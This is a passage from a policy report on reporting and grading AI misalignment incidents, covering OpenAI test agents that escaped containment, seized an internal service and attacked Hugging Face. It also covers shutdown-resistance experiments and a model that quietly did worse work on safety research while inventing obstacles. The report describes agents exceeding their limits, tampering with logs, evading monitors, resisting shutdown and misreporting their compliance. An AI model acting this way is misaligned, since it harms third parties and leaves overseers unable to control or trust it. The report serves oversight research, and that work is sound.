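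On June 27, the staff who investigated the alert learned that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The report does not explain this advice, but the activity may have looked normal because the test involved hacking. More seriously, the staff missed that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. OpenAI discovered this only on July 5, after heavy activity had caused an outage.

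OpenAI then blocked the route the agents had used to take control. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, and the agents were back on the internet by July 8.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports, citing people Reuters interviewed, that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after someone had notified the FBI. The agents were still active on July 19, when they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

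### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

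The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Some of the test's 898 tasks appear to be impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems to find out how the test was scored. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but they usually continued. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

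The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on AI to read them. They warn that the AI made errors and may have presented the agents too charitably. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. METR therefore did not test OpenAI's account of the decisions on June 27 and July 7. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question.

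### Why the state laws may not have applied

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the incident, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared it with the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require harm that did not occur. For example, the agents had arguably escaped OpenAI's control, but loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

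The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has several elements, all of which must be present:

| Element | Reason to think it was present | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding it |
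| Not in an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior | The test was meant to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not an attack on a real company | It was still a test of hacking |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a cyberattack on their own | Nobody was hurt, financial damage was limited, and most improvements in AI add some risk |

Arnold and Llerena wrote before the August reports, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that at least 20% of the agents it studied had shown clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, all of which appeared to be small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors saw. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organizations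 examined different records.

The agents' stated aim in tampering was to fool the automated scorer, which does not clearly count as one of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring." But METR also found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, including by faking routine health checks on OpenAI's systems. They seldom reasoned about hiding from people. Overall, the case that the agents were deceptive is stronger than it looked in July, but it is still open to dispute.

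KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion for evaluations. The wording of the exclusion supports their view, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception.

Arnold and Llerena considered catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. The agents carried out a cyberattack on their own and evaded their developer's control, and the definition covers both. But a company judging its own case could easily conclude that the incident did not materially increase the risk of a disaster as large as the law requires.

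California officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. That was 16 days before the evidence about tampering became public. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also judged in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell below the state thresholds.

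The legislature expected some incidents to happen before a model's release. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, requires the state's reporting system to record whether an incident involved internal use of a model. But the definition is narrow, so few such incidents are likely to be reported.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes companies establish deception and increased risk before they report, although reports are meant to help officials discover such things. The incident supports their objection, since the evidence on deception came from researchers who spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand transcripts. If California's 15-day reporting period had started when METR published its findings, a report would have been due on September 10, seven weeks after OpenAI told the public about the incident.

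### When a report would have been due

The same events give very different dates under other triggers. The table uses the two deadlines in the state laws, 72 hours and 15 days:

| Trigger | Start of the period | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Never | No report | No report |
| Serious harm to another company | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |
| Reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | Probably never; July 20 at the earliest | July 23 at the earliest | August 4 at the earliest |
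| Suspected unauthorized behavior | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Voluntary near-miss report | Possible from late May | No deadline | No deadline |

A reporting rule triggered only by death or injury would not have applied. One that also covered serious harm to another company would have applied on July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. OpenAI told the public the next day, before either deadline, so the rule would have added little here, though it would matter more for a company that preferred to stay silent.

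A reasonable-belief threshold would not have led to an earlier report, because the company must reasonably believe that the event meets every element of the definition of a critical safety incident. On June 27 the staff had good evidence of what the agents were doing but almost none about its wider significance.

Suppose a developer had to report whenever it reasonably suspected that a model had exceeded its authorized limits. By June 27, OpenAI's staff had confirmed that agents were using the service for purposes nobody had approved, so the company would have had to report this whether the agents were misaligned, confused or responding to a badly designed test. Its first notice could have stated in two sentences that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and moving through the research network, and that the company had decided to let the test continue.

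With a 72-hour deadline, that notice would have arrived by June 30, a week before OpenAI resumed testing and 11 days before the break-in. With California's 15-day deadline, it could have arrived as late as July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems, so California's deadline would have been too slow for this incident even with a much lower threshold.

A voluntary system would not have required a report by any date, but it might have offered an incentive to file one. NASA's aviation system protects pilots from penalties if they file within 10 days, and 10 days from June 27 was July 7, the day testing resumed. It's hard to say whether anyone would have filed. Pilots report partly to avoid losing their licenses, whereas an engineer who lets a test continue usually faces no penalty that a report could waive. The agents did not report one another, so any voluntary report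 would have had to come from staff.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the incident, that the newest models were not being adequately monitored. A confidential outside channel would have let them report their concerns to someone outside the company.

### Whose knowledge counts

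The June 27 date assumes that the period starts when the on-call staff understood the alert. Other starting points are reasonable:

| Who had noticed a problem | Date | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal team | About May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| The on-call staff | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| The staff who investigated the outage | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |

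Under the drug safety rules, the period starts when anyone working for the company has the necessary information. If the same principle applied here, the first report would have been due in late May or early June, more than a month before the break-in. If only the knowledge of senior leaders counted, the period might not have started before the break-in. A rule that doesn't specify whose knowledge counts also gives companies a reason to keep their leaders uninformed.

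The voluntary European code of practice could have set a reporting deadline just before the attack. It allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the takeover that OpenAI discovered on July 5 qualified, a report would have been due on July 10. But OpenAI could have argued that damage confined to its own research systems did not qualify.

### Hindsight

On June 27, staff saw agents in a hacking test doing something that resembled hacking, in an environment that was supposed to contain them. The importance of that day is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but it also wrote that after the event.

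A report on June 30 would also have left out the most important fact, because OpenAI did not yet know that agents controlled the service. OpenAI could not have identified the flaw that let the agents out in July either, since it was different from the earlier ones and still unknown. Follow-up reports would have helped with the first problem. After July 5, OpenAI could have reported that the containment had failed again, and more seriously. Someone who read the reports together might have doubted the containment as a whole, even without knowing what its next flaw was.

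The hindsight objection is weaker for the May warning. OpenAI had barred those agents from the internet, so a reporting rule written in advance could have listed unauthorized internet access as a reportable event, much as aviation rules list landing on a taxiway. The June alert is harder to fit into such a list because scanning a network may be part of a legitimate test.

### How many similar alerts were harmless

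The replay includes only alerts that came before a break-in. OpenAI's report doesn't say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and without that number nobody can tell how useful the June alert was as a warning. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask every developer how often its internal models exceeded their authorized limits in the past year and how many of those events it disclosed.

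There is some evidence that such behavior is not rare. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The rate of such incidents can't be calculated from this count alone.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these incidents triggered California's law. The law also didn't cover a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. Reuters first reported that incident in September. AI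 Incident Database's *Incident 1604* links to another case that month, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside sites 53 times.

This cluster of disclosures shows that several developers had incidents that no state law required them to report. It doesn't prove that incidents became more common. Publicity may have led companies to look harder or to disclose more, as it can with reports of drug side effects.

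An invented example shows why the number of harmless alerts matters. Suppose that five developers each have 50 alerts a year like the one on June 27, and that one of the 250 comes before a serious attack. If the developers reported them all, the recipient would get about one report every working day, and each would have a 0.4% chance of being the one before the attack. By the decision rule from the start of this report, reporting would be worthwhile if the benefit of catching the real case were more than 249 times the harm of a false report.

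If each developer instead had 5,000 such alerts, the recipient would get about 100 every working day, and the required ratio would be almost 25,000 to 1. NASA's analysts handle more than 500 aviation reports a day, so enough specialists could handle 100, but a state office that expected a few reports a year would be overwhelmed.

A reporting rule limited to events like control of an internal service or unauthorized internet access would help, because these are much stronger evidence of danger than a network scan. It would have produced fewer reports and still covered the May sighting and the July 5 discovery, but it would have missed the June 27 alert as the staff understood it at the time.

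### Whether a report would have led to action

The most serious doubt is about who receives the reports. OpenAI knew more than any regulator could have learned from a short notice, and it resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its services. According to The New York Times, the two employees who emailed executives were told the tests had to move ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems that people report.

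There is little reason to think a state office would have done better with a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports will be little use if they stay in an agency with limited authority. The FAA had data on thousands of close passes near Washington before the 2025 collision and still left the helicopter route open.

An outside report could still have changed what happened inside the company. In early July, different people at OpenAI knew about the May sighting, the June alert and the takeover, and the leaders in charge did not see how important the message board was. If a report form had required OpenAI to say whether anything similar had happened before, someone would have had to find out. This is speculation, but this effect would not have required the regulator to have the power to stop the test.

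OpenAI's one prompt outside report went to JFrog, the company that makes the shared service's software. On July 6, a day after discovering the takeover, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that the agents had used. Software companies customarily report such flaws to whoever can fix them. No comparable custom covered the agents' behavior, so OpenAI did not tell outsiders within a day that agents were repeatedly escaping their limits.

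Warning Hugging Face would also have been useful. Agents had already written files to its site in May, and it could have watched for more. A warning might not have prevented the attack, but it could have shortened the week between July 13, when Hugging Face shut the agents out, and July 20, when the two companies established whose agents they were. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. A confidential report to a state office would have helped with this only if the office had passed the warning on.

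Doubt about the recipient can be added to the earlier calculation. Let p be the chance that an alert is the important one, a the chance that a report prevents the harm, L the loss it would prevent, and C the cost of a false report. Reporting is worthwhile when

p × a × L > (1 − p) × C.

With p at 0.4% and a at 10%, L must be more than 2,490 times C to justify the reports. If a false report cost $1,000 in staff time, the loss would have to exceed about $2.5 million. A loss that large is plausible for an attack of this size, since METR estimates that its six-day investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of computing. If the recipient never acts, a is zero, and no loss is large enough to justify the reports on these grounds.

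Officials have had to seek the facts afterward. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena.

OpenAI has since adopted a kind of suspicion trigger for its own staff. Its monitors now alert safety and security staff to the most severe signs of misalignment at any hour. Unless staff can conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, although it designed that monitoring with the incident in mind. Under the new rule, staff would probably have had to pause the test after the June 27 alert, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

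## Grading whether AI behavior points to misalignment

After a developer pauses a model that has done something alarming, investigators have to work out why the model did it. Drug reviewers use the WHO-UMC categories and the Naranjo scale to judge whether a drug caused a reaction, but AI investigators have no comparable scale in common use. Such a scale would rate how strongly the evidence supports an unintended aim over more ordinary explanations, such as a software bug, an unclear instruction, role-play, or a user who prompted the behavior.

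The grade would measure how strongly a model's behavior points to misalignment, not how much damage it did. Two incidents in *Scheming in the wild* show the difference. In one, Google's coding tool Antigravity misunderstood an instruction to clear a cache and deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. In the other, Google's Gemini model mentioned a detail from a user's stored history, planned in its written reasoning to hide where the detail came from, and told the user it had only made a logical inference. The first incident did far more harm, but the second is better evidence of deception. Severity scales already exist, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades a loss of control by severity and duration.

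### Incidents that users post online

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, comes closest to grading causes on a large scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute funds it. Its first study, *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026:

| Step | What the researchers did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
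| Collection | Searched for posts that mentioned AI together with words for scheming or shock, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | Had a cheap language model discard posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, score each post from 0 to 9, and kept scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
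| Merging | Combined posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The pre-screening model had instructions to keep anything doubtful, and of the 183,420 posts, which the study calls transcripts, only 895 (about one in 205) went on to score 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event greatly reduced the count for a few famous cases. For example, 112 of the 895 posts were about one agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated orders to stop.

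The scores combine the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behavior:

| Score | Main criteria | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Irrelevant, an ordinary error, or a claim without evidence | Excluded |
| 3 | Some evidence, but other explanations are at least as plausible | Excluded |
| 4 | Unusual behavior, but the evidence is incomplete or other explanations remain plausible | Excluded |
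| 5 | Clear evidence, and ordinary explanations are less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behavior minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of limited behavior, such as a single unexpected act | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
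| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behavior | 0 |

A causality scale would mainly cover the scores from 3 to 5, where the scorer weighs ordinary explanations against a worrying one. Higher scores depend partly on what the model did, so an incident in which an agent disobeyed one small instruction would probably score only 6, even if the user posted a perfect record of it.

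Nearly three quarters of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A minimum score of 6 would have reduced the count to 182, and a minimum of 7 would have reduced it to 30. The 698 also include cases of misalignment without concealment and concealment without misalignment, so not all of them are cases of scheming.

In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this. That makes user prompting a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

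To check the scoring, two experts graded 52 posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70 by weighted kappa. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the best result of the nine models tested. The two figures are not quite comparable, because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual errors, which makes the consensus easier to match. The researchers also chose the model by its performance on these same 52 posts, so it may do somewhat worse on others.

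### The 4.9-fold rise

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Chance can't explain an increase that large, but a growing number of posts could explain part of it. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed pre-screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Since

4.9 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.9,

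the number of incidents per pre-screened post almost tripled. More talk about scheming therefore doesn't account for the whole rise.

That still doesn't mean models became more inclined to misbehave. Developers released several more capable agents during those five months, and people may have used agents more, given them riskier work or become better at documenting what went wrong. The study has no count of how often agents behaved properly. If agent use had also grown 4.9-fold, the risk per use would not have changed.

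The posts are also self-selected. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, so coding agents are probably overrepresented and uses in health care or schools underrepresented. Many professionals can't post their employer's records, and other people may not notice anything odd. Some screenshots may be fake. *Scheming in the wild* compares its data to the UK's Yellow Card reports, which are useful together even though nobody can confirm each one. The comparison is fair, but drug regulators can compare reports on one product with reports on all other products. The Observatory doesn't try to rank models by their tendency to scheme.

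The Observatory's later counts are harder to interpret. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 306 incidents for July 2026 and 158 for June, with a running total of 1,664. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that June and July were the two highest months so far, and that the share of incidents with more serious consequences also grew. But the first study had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, more than in either month. The Observatory has probably changed its method or definitions, so joining the two series would be a mistake. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, and the publicity may have prompted more people to post. The Observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to talk about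 problems.

Automated grading can add its own errors. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, treats a news story about the July count as an incident. It lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although cyberattacks do not normally injure people.

### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale that rates the overall danger. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to give early warning of an attack. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. The warning level depends on where these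 appear and how many appear together:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
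| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

A case usually moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when the behavior occurs outside the laboratory, and from Level 2 to Level 3 when isolated events start to form a pattern. Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

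The institute applied the scale to that summer's incidents in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). It placed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's break-ins and an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute at Level 2, because the agents had reached real systems and every case involved acquiring resources without authorization. In the UK case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

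Level 2 looks too low by the scale's own wording. The think tank found three indicators in the UK case (deception, manipulation and unauthorized acquisition of resources), and Level 3 lists two in the same system. Level 4 lists three, but it may require all its criteria to be met together, and the UK institute found no evidence of harm. The article doesn't explain why Level 3 did not apply. Different readers could easily assign different levels to the same events, as drug reviewers do with the same report.

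The levels also leave mostly open why a system acted as it did. Some indicators, such as acquiring resources without permission, describe what a system did, while others, such as scheming, include a judgment about why. Someone has to make that judgment before the level is of much use, and the think tank acknowledges that this is difficult. It asked the companies to reveal the prompts they had used, which would help separate the models' own behavior from the effects of badly specified limits.

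### The dispute over evidence of scheming

In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that the evidence for AI scheming was weaker than it looked. They compared research on scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which scientists relied heavily on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals' behavior.

*Scheming in the wild* summarizes several criticisms of misalignment experiments. Some experiments produced striking examples but tested no hypothesis. Others used artificial settings or prompts that encouraged bad behavior, so the model may only have been playing an evil AI. Such experiments can show what a model is able to do when pushed, but not what it tends to do in ordinary use.

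The Observatory replies that its incidents come from ordinary use, so nobody designed them to provoke scheming. That answers the complaint about artificial settings but not the one about anecdotes, because each post is an anecdote and the collection has no comparison group. The most harmful incidents, such as deleted databases, are among those that incompetence may explain best.

The AI Security Institute's 2026 incident answers the complaint about leading prompts better. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the AI Security Institute described it as the first clear real-world case of such autonomy and deception without specific prompting. The testers had not told the agent to invent people, though the setting was still unusual because they had allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse.

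Neither reply removes the need for controlled comparisons, which change one feature of a case and measure the effect. Critics of the early experiments and people who take scheming seriously can agree on this kind of test.

### Rerunning a case with one change

Rerunning an incident resembles rechallenge with a suspected drug, but it is much easier to justify, because investigators can isolate a copy of the model and repeat the case thousands of times without endangering anyone. Each explanation predicts a different result:

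| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Fix or replace the surrounding software | The behavior stops |
| Unclear instruction | State the instruction plainly | The behavior stops |
| Role-play | Remove anything that suggests a story or puzzle | The behavior stops |
| User prompting | Remove the user's leading remarks | The behavior stops |
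| Unintended aim | Remove whatever the model would gain | The behavior stops, but it continues under the other four changes |

The first step is to repeat the case unchanged to find out how often the behavior occurs. Suppose an agent disables a monitor in 1% of runs. If an engineer clarifies the instructions and then sees ten clean runs, they have almost no evidence that the change helped, because ten runs with the old instructions would all be clean about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). The engineer would need about 300 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the new wording had lowered the rate.

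The shutdown test from the start of this report is a good example of the method. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind changed only the instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown. Palisade Research replied that it had never blamed the resistance on a drive to survive, and its researchers also think the models were mostly trying to finish the task.

The same change had less effect on other models. In Palisade's first trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report. One of Palisade's later prompts told models that allowing a shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction," but OpenAI's reasoning models often disabled the shutdown script, according to Palisade Research. Some models afterward claimed to have complied while describing what they had done to prevent the shutdown.

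Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers generally want the system prompt to take precedence, so if unclear priority were the only problem, moving the instruction there should have helped. Unclear wording therefore explains Gemini's behavior in the DeepMind test much better than that of OpenAI's models in Palisade's trials.

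### Covert underperformance on safety research

A comparison can also reveal misbehavior that nobody would recognize in a single log. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the other.

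An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. This makes it less likely that the safety versions were simply harder or less clear. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, which is understandable because Astra also failed most items under the capabilities framing. The chance of failure was about 90% under one framing and 84% under the other, so a single failure is only

0.90 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.07

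times as likely when the work is framed as safety research. It provides almost no evidence of underperformance. To detect a gap of this size reliably, an investigator would need roughly 500 items under each framing, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

The comparison identified what set off the drop in performance, but OpenAI did not find exactly what in the model caused it. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also wrote that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The doubts themselves may therefore be close to what OpenAI wanted from the model, but it did not want the model to hide them behind poor work. Under this report's definition, unintended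 means are enough for misalignment.

The rerun made a dramatic act look more ordinary in the DeepMind test and a series of ordinary failures look more suspicious in the OpenAI test. An investigator who judged both models by how alarming their logs looked would probably have ranked them in the wrong order.

### An illustrative five-grade scale

The scale below is original to this report. No regulator or company uses it, and nobody has tested whether different reviewers would reach the same grades. It doesn't use points because there is no good basis yet for weighting each kind of evidence.

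| Grade | Evidence for the proposed aim or method |
|---|---|
| 1. Unlikely | An ordinary explanation fits, and a check such as a rerun supports it |
| 2. Possible | An ordinary explanation and an unintended aim or method both fit, and no check has separated them |
| 3. Probable | Ordinary explanations are less plausible, but reruns have not ruled out all the main ones |
| 4. Strongly supported | Controlled reruns reproduce the behavior, make the main ordinary explanations unlikely, and show that it changes as the proposed aim or method predicts |
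| 5. Established | As for grade 4, and further evidence identifies what in the model or its training produces the behavior, with confirmation from a second team |

A case gets no grade while essential information is missing. The reviewer must also state exactly what the grade is about before assigning it, since the same evidence can support one claim and undermine another:

| Case | Claim | Grade | Reason |
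|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in the shutdown test | It resists in order to preserve itself | 1 | The resistance disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown priority |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in the shutdown test | It knowingly puts its task above an order to allow shutdown | 2 | Some resistance survived a warning, but the model sometimes took the shutdown message for part of the challenge |
| OpenAI's reasoning models in Palisade's test | The same | 3 | Resistance continued under very clear instructions, but they may have treated the setting as a puzzle |
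| GPT-6 Astra on safety research | It covertly does worse work | 4 | Performance fell with the framing on matched tasks, and an earlier model showed no such gap |
| GPT-6 Astra on safety research | It aims to obstruct safety research in general | 2 | Ethical doubts about particular tasks could explain the gap equally well |

Some of these grades are debatable. A skeptic might give Astra a 3 for covertly doing worse work, arguing that the safety framing could trigger a learned caution that lowers the quality of its code even if Astra isn't trying to hide anything. The staff's reports of invented obstacles are evidence against this explanation, but they describe particular cases and weren't part of the measured comparison.

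The 4 also applies to Astra's general tendency, not to any one task. A researcher with only one failed assignment to go on could give a 2 at most. A post in the Observatory's collection could rarely get more than a 3, however clear the screenshot, because nobody has rerun the case. The matplotlib incident would probably be a 3.

### Models that recognize tests

A rerun is informative only if the model behaves as it did in the original case. Suppose a model with an unintended aim misbehaves in 40% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of reruns. The reruns will show misbehavior in only

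0.10 × 40% = 4%

of cases. An investigator who clarified the instructions at the same time might credit the new wording with a tenfold improvement. Repeating the case unchanged would expose this mistake, because the rate would be 4% there too. It wouldn't help if the change itself made the case look more like a test, as an explicit warning about a coming shutdown might.

The problem is getting worse. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that this made the results of its tests less useful.

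Models also make the opposite mistake. The Observatory found cases in which Gemini took a real conversation for a test and changed its answers. In one of Anthropic's security exercises, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public site, and it ran on 15 systems belonging to people outside the exercise. Rerunning the case with a stronger hint that everything was simulated might produce more misbehavior, and making it look more real might produce less. Either result would be evidence about the model's beliefs, but it wouldn't settle what the model would do with accurate information.

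### Unreliable reasoning and missing records

Claude's written reasoning in that exercise could support two different grades. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Claude recognized that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. A reviewer could see that conclusion as a sincere but mistaken belief or as a convenient excuse. Anthropic first saw it as a mistaken belief, then moved toward seeing it as an excuse after more experiments.

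Written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced a model's actions, so *Scheming in the wild* advises extra caution with incidents in which the reasoning is the main evidence. A model could write that it should conceal something and then not do it, or conceal something without writing about it. OpenAI found that models in Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when instructed to try, though the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Grades 4 and 5 should therefore depend on what a model did across controlled runs, with its reasoning as supporting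 evidence.

To rerun a case, an investigator needs the full prompt, the files and tools the agent had, the software around it and the same version of the model. A screenshot on X rarely includes all of these. Companies often have more of this information, but outsiders may not see it. METR, for example, could not have graded the May and June warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, because it had very few transcripts from those months. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that methods of detecting a loss of control have not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

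A case with no usable log can't be graded, and a busy reviewer who sets it aside could miss an agent that successfully hid its actions. If there is reason to think the agent deleted or altered the log, the reviewer should treat the missing or altered record as a second incident and investigate whether a bug, an instruction or the agent's own choice explains it.

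## Proposed reporting systems for AI

The records that investigators need to grade or rerun a case usually stay inside the company whose model misbehaved. Several groups have proposed ways to get those records, or at least a summary of what happened, to outsiders. Wei and Heim compared nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to identify what designers of a reporting system for AI must decide. Their list covers the system's purpose, who files and receives reports, which events count, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The proposals for AI differ on nearly all of these.

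Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. Under that definition, a model's lie to its developer counts only if it could have led to harm, which is often harder to judge than whether the model lied. The most detailed proposal, SAFE, instead mainly lists things an AI agent might do.

### What SAFE would require

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The chipmaker Nvidia launched the alliance on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The alliance had more than 120 members when it published a draft of SAFE for comment on August 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

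Companies would join voluntarily, but members would then have to report. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of event that the draft covers:

- an AI system gets into or exploits another organization's system without authorization
- an AI system breaches confidential information
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized

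Members would also report certain near misses. The item on probing is a suspicion trigger because the operator only has to suspect a problem, whether or not the agent succeeds. But it applies only if the agent continues after the operator becomes suspicious. An operator who stopped the agent at once would have nothing to report under this item, though the near-miss rule might still apply.

The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company could explain that its model believed a target was simulated, but it would still have to report the attack. Anthropic, which at first explained its models' break-ins largely this way, could have included that explanation in its report and revised it later. The rule also avoids a problem that LawAI, a legal research group, sees in the state laws, which require a basic report only if several disputed facts are all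 true.

The draft sets a series of deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
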